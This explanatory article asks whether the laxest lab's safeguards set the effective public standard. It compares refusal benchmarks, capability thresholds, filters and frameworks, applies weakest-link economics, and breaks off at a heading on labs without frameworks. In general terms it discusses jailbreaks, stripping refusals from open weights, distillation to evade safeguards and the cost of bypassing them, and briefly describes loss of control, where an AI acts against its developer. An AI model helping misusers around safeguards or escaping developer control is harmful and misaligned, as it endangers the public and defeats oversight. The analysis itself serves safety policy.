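# When AI labs adopt different safety restrictions, does the weakest policy set the effective standard?

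## How AI labs restrict dangerous uses, and two ways a weak policy could set the standard

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Their models can help a virologist design a vaccine or a security engineer find a flaw in a hospital's network, but much of that help would also be useful to someone who wants to spread a disease or break into the hospital's network. So the labs restrict some uses. Each lab largely decides for itself how strict to be, and their restrictions differ widely.

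*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models with 15 requests about dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each request asked for practical steps towards a harmful goal and offered no medical or defensive reason. Every model received each request five times, which gave it 75 chances to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all 75 times, while Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral AI, refused once. Someone refused by GPT-5.5 could therefore have sent the same request to Mistral Large 3 and almost always got some sort of reply. The test did not measure how useful those replies were. A program searched the first 600 characters of each response for phrases of refusal, so a vague or mistaken answer counted the same as a correct one.

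The *effective standard* here means the protection the public gets from all available models together, as opposed to what any one lab promises in its policy. If the person whom GPT-5.5 refused opens Mistral Large 3 and gets working help there, then the effective standard for that task is Mistral's, however careful OpenAI has been. The standard could also fall more slowly, if OpenAI lost customers to less strict rivals and relaxed its own rules to win them back. These are two separate ways a weak policy could set the standard, and both depend on what the restrictions are and how they work.

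### What the restrictions are and where they act

The first restriction applied to a model is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, sets one at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that labs typically test for such abilities during training, before release and afterwards. When a model crosses a threshold, the lab must protect the model's trained parameters (its "weights") from theft, add safeguards against misuse and, under most of the policies, delay release until those safeguards are ready.

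A model can therefore answer nearly every request without breaking its developer's policy, if the developer judges it too weak to be dangerous. Weidener and colleagues included Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a model below the frontier, and it refused only one of the 75 requests, even though Meta has a published framework with thresholds.

Filters are separate systems that act much later, each time someone uses the model. They check requests or answers and block those on dangerous biological or cyber topics. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its safety policy includes an October 2024 plan for how the parts should fit together. Under this plan, classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories, check each request as it arrives. Other classifiers score the answer while the main model is still writing it, so that the system can step in before the answer is complete. Slower checks follow,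 in which a cheap model might scan the exchange and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff then patch any new jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

A filter can send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company's announcement of the two models it launched in June 2026. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

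Labs also train models themselves to decline dangerous requests, and from outside it can be hard to tell a trained refusal from a filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biological risk, counts the two separately. In RefusalBench, every refusal from Anthropic's models on the 15 harmful requests came back as a block by the system around the model. The difference between a trained refusal and a filter matters a good deal once a developer no longer controls the model.

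Access controls are rules about who may use a model or capability. Anthropic combines them with filters in Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model. Fable has the filters on and is open to everyone, while Mythos has some of them off and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. At the June launch, a small group of cyber defenders got the version without cyber filters. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology filters but keep the cyber ones. By November, organisations in either field could apply through a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 2024 plan was to check an applicant's general trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial.

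Nearly all of these restrictions depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes Fable's safeguards as a layer that Anthropic adds when the model runs, separate from the weights. The developer also can't restrict access, since there is no account to check, or monitor use, since it never sees the conversations. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken them with further training. CBS News reported on both weaknesses in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The lab can still apply a capability threshold, but only when it decides whether to publish the weights, because it can't take them back afterward.

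### How the policies began

No law required any of this at first. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a lab's public statement of which capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, then called ARC Evals, had proposed the idea. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely following the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. It put the models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable, or added too little to what a search engine provides, for that knowledge to be useful. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if expert testers could get meaningful help from it in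 causing a catastrophe. Anthropic hoped other labs would adopt the scheme and start a "race to the top", in which a lab has to solve safety problems before it can release stronger models.

Others did adopt it, at least on paper. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides no penalty for breaking them. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so two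 signatories could keep every commitment and still have quite different rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and Mistral AI, the maker of the model that refused once in 75 attempts. The published frameworks keep changing. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a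 framework and comply with it, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

### The misuse argument

Differences between policies are the raw material for both arguments. One of them is about people who want to do harm, and it runs like this:

1. Several available models are capable enough to help with the harmful task.
2. The restrictions on those models differ.
3. A person whom one model refuses can find and use another.
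4. One success is enough for the harm.

Therefore the public has only as much protection as the weakest capable model provides, where "weakest" means the one with the weakest restrictions.

A weak policy lowers the effective standard only if the model is capable enough to help. A chatbot that refuses nothing but knows no virology does not lower the standard for biological weapons. RefusalBench is good evidence that restrictions differed among the models of spring 2026, but it provides little evidence about capability, since nobody checked whether the replies would have helped. A lab can also gain a capable model by copying another lab's model through distillation, without catching up by its own research. Anthropic said it filters distillation attempts because a rival that copies Fable 5's abilities could release them without the safeguards.

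The premise about finding another model is a claim about human behaviour. It describes displacement, in which a would-be misuser moves from a model that refuses to one that does not. To do this, the person has to know or find out which model is lax, get access to it, perhaps set it up on rented hardware, and not give up along the way.

The last premise limits the argument to harms that a single successful request can enable. If someone wants to release a pathogen, earlier refusals offer no protection once one request succeeds. With ordinary fraud, a swindler who gets help from only one of five models may well cheat fewer people than one who gets help from all five, in which case each strict lab has reduced the damage somewhat.

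Nothing in the argument requires any lab to change its policy. The strict labs can hold firm for ever and the conclusion still follows.

### The competition argument

The other argument is about the labs themselves:

1. Restrictions cost a lab money or speed.
2. Laxer rivals gain from that cost.
3. Labs respond by loosening their own restrictions.

Labs' policies therefore drift towards the laxest one. Economists call this a race to the bottom, whereas Anthropic hoped in 2023 that policies would become stricter.

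Safeguards can hinder harmless work, and the effect is measurable. In September 2026 Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos, still one model with two sets of safeguards, and published test results for both in the same table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the release, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. In biology, Anthropic had admitted at Fable 5's launch that its filters were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring risky work such as virology. A lab may make such a change because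 a rival is taking its customers or because it has built a better filter, and the drop in blocks alone is not enough to tell which.

Weidener and colleagues describe how a model with laxer restrictions might gain users. Researchers now use language models to run many steps of protein design in sequence, and if the model refuses at any step, the work stops. A biologist choosing between Claude, Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen for this job therefore has a reason to prefer one whose refusal policy lets the work finish. AI companies already advertise their new models as less prone to needless refusals.

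The argument depends most on the premise that labs give way under this pressure, but neither the benchmark gap nor the biologist's choice establishes whether they do.

### How one argument can hold without the other

The weakest policy can set the effective standard even when it doesn't lead other labs to weaken theirs. For example, three labs might all have models that could help carry out a cyberattack that blacks out a region's power grid. Two of the labs filter such requests and the third does not. The two strict labs sell mainly to law firms and publishers, whose work rarely triggers a cyber filter, so they lose no business to the third lab and keep their policies unchanged for years. The competition argument fails in this case, but the misuse argument holds because an attacker whom both strict labs refuse can get help from the third.

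In a variation of this case, the third lab's model is good enough for everyday programming but far too weak to help attack a power grid, and the strict labs sell mainly to programmers. The misuse argument fails here because it requires the third lab's model to be capable enough to help an attacker whom the strict labs refuse. But the strict labs' filters keep interrupting programmers who have harmless questions about passwords or network settings, and some of those programmers leave for the third lab. To win them back, the strict labs keep narrowing their filters until a request for help attacking the grid gets through. The third lab's lax policy has then lowered the effective standard, even though its own model never helped an attacker.

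The two worlds call for different remedies. In the second, keeping the strict labs strict would be enough, for example through an agreement between them. In the first, they are already strict, and an agreement that leaves out the third lab would not change the attacker's options. Both arguments can also hold at once and reinforce each other. A lab that believes its refusals only send people elsewhere has less reason to keep refusing.

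## How separate safeguards combine into overall protection

Whether a lab's refusals protect anyone depends partly on what other labs do. A public good is a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a stable climate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that AI safety may be another. A lab pays the full cost of its own safety measures, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. Each lab can therefore gain by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding, and the labs together do too little safety work.

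How bad this gets depends on how the separate contributions combine. If ten neighbours collect money for a playground, every coin counts the same, whoever gives it. But when they each build a stretch of a shared flood wall, one low stretch can make the rest useless.

### Minimum, sum and maximum

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for combining contributions. Write x₁ to xₙ for what each of n people provides, and X for the amount of the public good they all end up with:

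- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

*Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) describes Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest-link rule, a circular island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a wedge of land running from the centre to the sea and decides how high to build the dike along its shore. The island has no government to make anyone build. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest dike, so if nine citizens build to three metres and the tenth builds to one, everybody has one metre of protection.

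The best-shot rule applies when one success protects everyone. Suppose one lab's model finds a flaw in a widely used web server and the maintainers fix it everywhere. Attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever model they use, even if the other labs' models found nothing.

Under the weakest-link rule, the capable lab with the weakest restrictions sets the effective standard for misuse. The sum rule counts every lab's strictness, and a natural weight for each lab is the number of would-be misusers who come to it.

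Many real cases fall in between. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are weights. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. The result approaches the lowest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as ρ rises towards plus infinity. Economists call a good with ρ below 1 a "weaker-link" good, meaning that low contributions matter more than high ones, but the high ones still count.

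For example, if two labs have equal weights of one half and safeguard scores of 8 and 2, overall protection is 5, the average, when ρ is 1. It falls to 3.2 when ρ is −1 and to about 2.3 when ρ is −5, close to the minimum of 2. At ρ = −1, raising the weaker lab's score from 2 to 3 increases overall protection by 1.16, while raising the stronger lab's from 8 to 9 increases it by only 0.07. Misuse of AI is probably a weaker-link problem most of the time, because only some misusers will find the laxest lab.

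### Who pays for protection under each rule

The rule also affects how much each party chooses to provide. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked this out for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Party i puts in effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(X), which rises with the combined effort X, though by less and less. The party's expected payoff is then

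vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ

A party working alone would add effort until the benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, vᵢP′(xᵢ) = cᵢ. The more a party gains from protection relative to its costs, the more effort it makes. Suppose three labs working alone would choose 9, 7 and 3 units of effort.

Under the sum rule, the keenest lab provides all 9 units and the other two provide none, since a tenth unit wouldn't be worth providing for either of them. The best-shot rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, the total can't exceed 3, because the least keen lab won't provide more than that and the other two gain nothing by providing more than it does.

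A new lab can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This fits Varian's finding that when parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a sum-rule system more reliable. When the parties are all identical, their number doesn't affect reliability.

All this assumes that a lab's only reward for its own effort is a share in the common protection. Labs also want to avoid scandals and lawsuits, and some of their customers prefer a careful supplier. Motives like these could explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much stricter than Mistral Large 3 in RefusalBench. If common protection were the only reward and the weakest-link rule held exactly, OpenAI's extra refusals would protect nobody, and it would have no reason to make them.

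Varian also asked how the law could get parties to take enough care. Under the sum rule, a court can make whoever could have prevented the damage most cheaply pay for all of it, and that party will then take the right amount of care. This approach fails under the weakest-link rule, where everybody needs to take care but a party that expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to. Varian's answer is a negligence rule, under which the court sets a level of due care and a party pays only if it falls below that level. The level also gives everyone a common target.

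### Experiments with the weakest-link game

In the example of the three labs, they could settle on any common level from 0 to 3, although all three would be happiest at 3. If two labs provide 1, the third would waste 2 by providing 3, so "everyone provides 1" is stable.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link cases. A citizen who skimps on the lowest dike gets flooded too, so the incentive to free ride is weaker than under the sum rule, and it is strongest under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed them.

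Players who choose simultaneously can do much worse. The classic demonstration comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, they put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each one choose a number from 1 to 7, without any communication. In each round a student earned, in cents,

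60 + 20 × (lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number)

Each student earned 130 cents if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest number and the group played again.

The students' first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and within five rounds 96% were choosing 7, so the students evidently understood the game. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

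Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Within seven rounds, 90% of students who kept the same partner reached 7. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, the choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford's explanation is that players can't be sure what the others will do, and that this uncertainty matters more in a large group. To simplify the game, suppose the other players will each choose either 7 or 1. With these payoffs, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. If each is 95% likely to choose 7, a player with one partner has a 95% chance of a good result. A player in a group of fifteen needs all fourteen others to choose 7, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%, so choosing 1 is slightly better.

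There are far fewer frontier labs than students in those groups. With three rivals and the same 95% confidence in each, the chance for all three together is 86%. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six in a ten-round version of the game. Labs can also read one another's published policies before they set their own. In Varian's analysis, players who move in turn and can see the earlier moves reach the highest level that the least willing player will accept.

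So mutual distrust may be less of a problem for labs than it was for the students. A lab that prefers a low level of protection is harder to deal with, because trusting the other labs won't make it go higher. Labs also know less about their rivals' costs than about their policies. Barbieri and Malueg showed in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best stable outcome of a weakest-link game is inefficient.

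Caparrós and colleagues tested whether a voluntary agreement helps. Groups of eight played ten rounds of the students' game, and the numbers fell as usual. For the next ten rounds, players could join an agreement that took effect only if everyone who signed up then confirmed it. Each member proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to all members, while outsiders chose freely. Players confirmed an agreement in 80 of 90 cases, and the decline stopped. But even when all eight joined, the lowest number averaged 5.63, below the best possible 7.

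In a harsher version of the game, anyone who chose more than the group's lowest number earned nothing. Players confirmed 45 of the 46 agreements that all eight had signed up to, but only 3 of the 32 that left someone out. If labs think the same way, they will be reluctant to bind themselves to an agreement while a serious rival stays out of it, at least when being undercut would hurt them badly.

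### A worked example with four labs

An example with invented numbers makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose four labs have models that can help with the same harmful task. An attempt succeeds if the person gets help that works.

| Lab | Share of harmful attempts | Attempts that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 15% | 10% |
| D | 5% | 40% |

If everybody sticks with the lab they first tried, the overall success rate is the average weighted by the labs' shares:

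0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.3%

Lab D receives one attempt in twenty but accounts for nearly half of the successes. Even so, the overall success rate is 4.3%, far below lab D's 40%, and labs A and B account for most of that difference.

If nobody moves to lab D, 4.3% of people succeed. The rate rises to 7.9% if even one person in ten moves, and to 22.15% if half do. If everyone moves, 40% succeed and the weakest-link rule holds exactly.

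It could also be worse than 40%. A determined person might try all four labs, and would then fail only if all four refused. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 47%

Someone whom lab D turns away occasionally succeeds at lab C, or even at A or B, so "the weakest policy sets the standard" can slightly understate the danger. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the same clumsy request tends to fail everywhere, and any request that gets past a strict lab would also have got past lab D, then trying all four is no better than trying D alone, and the figure falls back to 40%.

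The example also shows where an improvement would help most. In the table below, either lab D cuts its success rate from 40% to 10%, or lab D stays at 40% and lab A, the largest, cuts its rate from 1% to zero.

| What misusers do | No change | Lab D improves to 10% | Lab A improves to 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody switches | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Half go to lab D | 22.15% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
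| Everyone goes to lab D | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone tries all four | 47% | 21% | 47% |

With full switching, lab A's perfect record does not lower the overall success rate, while lab D's modest improvement cuts it by three quarters and leaves lab D as lax as lab C. Lab D's improvement also does more good when nobody switches, but only because it is many more percentage points than lab A's. When nobody switches, a one-point improvement at lab A prevents ten times as much misuse as one at lab D, because lab A receives ten times as many attempts. Once more than about 31% of misusers go to lab D, a one-point improvement at lab D, the laxest lab, prevents more misuse than one at lab A, the largest.

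A lab that looks only at its own model will miss this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that the safeguards on its own AI assistant keep risk below a chosen level. Lab A could make a sound and useful argument of this kind about its 1%, but we still wouldn't know whether the people it refused had given up or gone to lab D.

### What decides which rule applies

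The worked example assumed that all four models could do the task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a lack of capability as a safety argument in its own right. If lab D's model can't do the task, its success rate is zero. C is then the laxest lab whose model can do it, and misusers who switch to the best available option succeed 10% of the time.

The effective standard therefore depends on model capability, which is not covered in any policy document. When lab D's next model becomes good enough, the rate under full switching rises from 10% to 40%, although no lab has changed its rules.

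In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of breaking frontier models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, and warned that terrorists stopped by one model could look for another. Such a person would care about the total cost of getting help, including the cost of switching models. Suppose it would take 5,000 dollars' worth of time and money to defeat the safeguards on the model the person already uses. Defeating those on a laxer model would take 50 dollars, plus 200 to find it and set it up, so the cheapest route costs 250 dollars. If the strict lab made its safeguards twice as expensive to defeat, the cheapest route would still cost 250 dollars, but if the lax lab raised the cost of defeating its own from 50 to 1,000 dollars, the cheapest route would cost 1,200.

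The strict lab's safeguards start to matter when switching to the lax model is expensive. If finding and setting up the lax model cost 6,000 dollars instead of 200, the person would stay with the strict one and have to get past its defences. Few people work out such sums, though. An organised group might compare models systematically, whereas an angry teenager may ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone and drop the idea when it refuses. The same policies can therefore come close to the weakest-link rule for the group and to the weighted average for teenagers. Estimating how many people of each kind there are requires empirical evidence.

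It also matters whether one success is enough to cause the full harm. In ordinary fraud, each successful swindler adds victims. In the worked example, 43 of 1,000 swindlers who never switch labs get help. If lab A helped none of them, 38 would get help, sparing the victims of the other five.

With a deadly pathogen, the risk that matters is the chance of at least one success, which depends on how many people try. If ten people try in a year and none of them switches labs, the chance that at least one gets help is 36%. Perfect safeguards at labs A, B and C would halve that to 18%, even if lab D stayed as it is. If a hundred people try, the same improvement would only lower the chance from 99% to 87%. With enough attempts, some people will use the laxest lab by accident, so its policy comes close to setting the standard even if nobody seeks it out.

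A person who gets help still has to obtain materials and make a weapon work before they can kill anyone. Most would presumably fail, which lowers all of these figures. A lab that turns away nine people out of ten may also be doing more good than the percentages suggest, if very few people are able to carry out an attack and each is likely to try only once.

### Loss of control inside a lab

Everything so far has involved a person choosing which model to use, but some of the most serious worries about AI don't. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. This could happen inside a lab, with a model the lab has never released. It doesn't depend on a refused user switching to another model, and a lab's rules about who may ask for what have little effect on it.

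Each lab that builds such systems then brings its own risk, and the risks add up. If q₁ to qₙ are the chances of a disaster at each lab, and the labs' failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

For small risks, the combined risk is very close to the plain sum. Four labs with invented risks of 1%, 1%, 2% and 4% have a combined risk of 7.8%, compared with a sum of 8%. If one of the two most careful labs eliminates its risk, the combined risk falls to 6.9%. If the most dangerous lab goes from 4% to 3%, it falls to 6.8%. Cutting a percentage point therefore lowers the combined risk by nearly the same amount whichever lab does it, whereas with misuse and full switching, lab A's improvement did not lower the risk at all.

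One reckless lab could cause a disaster for everyone, however careful the others were, so people sometimes call this a weakest-link problem too. In this example, the most dangerous lab contributes half the total risk. But the other labs contribute the rest, so when a careful lab becomes more careful, it lowers the total risk by about as much as it lowers its own. The best-shot rule is also relevant, because if one lab finds a better way to control its systems and publishes it, every other lab can use it.

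When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it argued that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this could make the world less safe, and that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

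Adding up the risks is not enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. In the example, a lab with a 1% risk lowers the total by about one percentage point if it stops work. The world becomes less safe only if the pause adds more than that to the other three labs' combined risk. That could happen if they took over the paused lab's customers and used the money to move faster, or if they had been relying on safety research that it stopped producing. A pause is less likely to raise the total risk if the lab is one of the more dangerous ones, because stopping its work removes more risk.

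## How far bio and cyber restrictions differ between labs

The misuse argument assumes that restrictions differ between labs. RefusalBench found large differences in how often models refused in spring 2026, but refusal rates don't measure what each lab has promised or how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. A lab's safeguards can be weaker or stronger than its policy requires.

### Biological thresholds

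The large American labs' written thresholds for biological risk are fairly similar. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these labs belong to, compared the wording used by Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six used slight variations on the same test of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The forum calls this "non-expert uplift", where uplift means the extra ability a person gets from the model.

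Several labs have since rewritten their frameworks but kept this core. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the novice threshold described earlier, which covers only known threats.

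Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies attackers by their resources instead of their education. A model crosses the threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to increase expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses scenarios, including one in which a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

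The labs differ more over help for experts. Anthropic's higher threshold covers novel weapons that could be as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", also covers helping experts develop something new, and a model can reach it by carrying out the whole process of making a dangerous pathogen without human help. Meta's policy covers more, because one of its scenarios is a skilled, well-resourced group producing a high-impact agent that already exists.

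SpaceXAI's framework, which still carries the company's older name, refers to thresholds without stating any of them in the version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). It shares a sentence with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. Both companies write that they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI lists the tiers.

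Six months earlier, xAI (2025) had committed to deploying a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The test measured how often the safeguards worked, not how dangerous the model would be without them. Still, it set a definite standard that the company could fail to meet, and the June version has no equivalent.

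Even the restrictions that labs share leave a lot to each lab's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant" uplift, so two labs could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold.

Labs could also disagree about what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. When the forum wrote its brief, Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available. Suppose a rival's free model already gives novices most of the help they need. A new model that helps slightly more would add a lot compared with 2021 but very little compared with today, so under Amazon's wording it might not cross the threshold. The forum noted that a fixed year prevents this drift, though it may become too rigid as the wider risk changes.

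### Cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reported growing agreement that frameworks should also cover advanced cyber threats. But the labs' cyber thresholds have much less in common than their biological ones.

OpenAI again has two levels for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a "reasonably hardened" (decently defended) target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Google has one level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

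Meta lists three outcomes. The first is a break-in at an organisation with typical security that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find. The third is mass fraud, such as long-running romance and investment scams. Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions mass fraud in its cyber threshold.

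Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The policy does not list all of the company's obligations, because Anthropic says it handles legal requirements, such as those of California's Senate Bill 53, in separate documents.

SpaceXAI strengthened its written cyber safeguards between December 2025 and June 2026, but over the same period it dropped its one biological number. In December xAI relied on basic refusals against cyber misuse, because outside tests had found its models less skilled at attacks than a human professional. By June it described frontier models as already able to give attackers meaningful help, and it listed refusal training, filters and monitoring among its defences.

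OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

### The same ability under five frameworks

Two hypothetical models show how much the wording of a threshold matters. The first can help a well-funded team of PhD biologists produce a known, highly lethal pathogen, but is not much use to novices. The second can break into a reasonably well-defended company network on its own. The table shows whether each ability would cross a threshold that requires safeguards.

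| Lab | Helps experts make a known pathogen | Breaks into a company network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No | No cyber threshold in this policy |
| OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Google | Only if the team counts as "medium resourced" | Only if it adds to expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, if it could cause casualties or financial loss on a large scale |
| SpaceXAI | No stated threshold | No stated threshold |

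The biological model falls between the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose lower ones are about novices and whose higher ones are mostly about novel weapons. This gap may not matter much for their best models, since a model that can guide experts through such work will often be able to help novices too, and Anthropic already keeps its biological safeguards on. A "no" in the table means only that the policy wouldn't require the lab to act. Anthropic, for example, put cyber filters on Fable 5 although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

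### Who runs the tests and who decides

No lab in the table relies on a pass mark on a single test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with quick evaluations that approximate the real danger, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Low scores can help rule that out. Because high scores don't prove it, OpenAI then brings in specialists and makes an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model hadn't.

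Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to cross before it reaches the dangerous level. When a model crosses one, experts examine how close it is to that level, and Google prepares a response. If the experts conclude that the model is still far from dangerous and its risks are acceptable, Google can respond by raising the alert threshold.

Meta chooses its tests to suit each model, so one that codes well enough will normally face cyber evaluations. It usually tests a version without safeguards to see the worst case. Anthropic wrote in July that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations it would rely on. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, but admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

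Labs also differ in what they must do after a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic commits to specific measures for its lower biological threshold, including filters at least as robust as its first-generation filters, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. Meta must reduce the risk to "moderate" before release. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and must halt development of a Critical one until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and may consider how well rivals have protected models of similar ability.

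In every case the company makes the decision itself:

- At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.
- At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.
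- At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide.
- Google leaves it to "the appropriate governance function", without naming one.
- SpaceXAI's framework doesn't name a decision-maker.

How large a harm must be to count can differ even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

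### Labs that publish no framework

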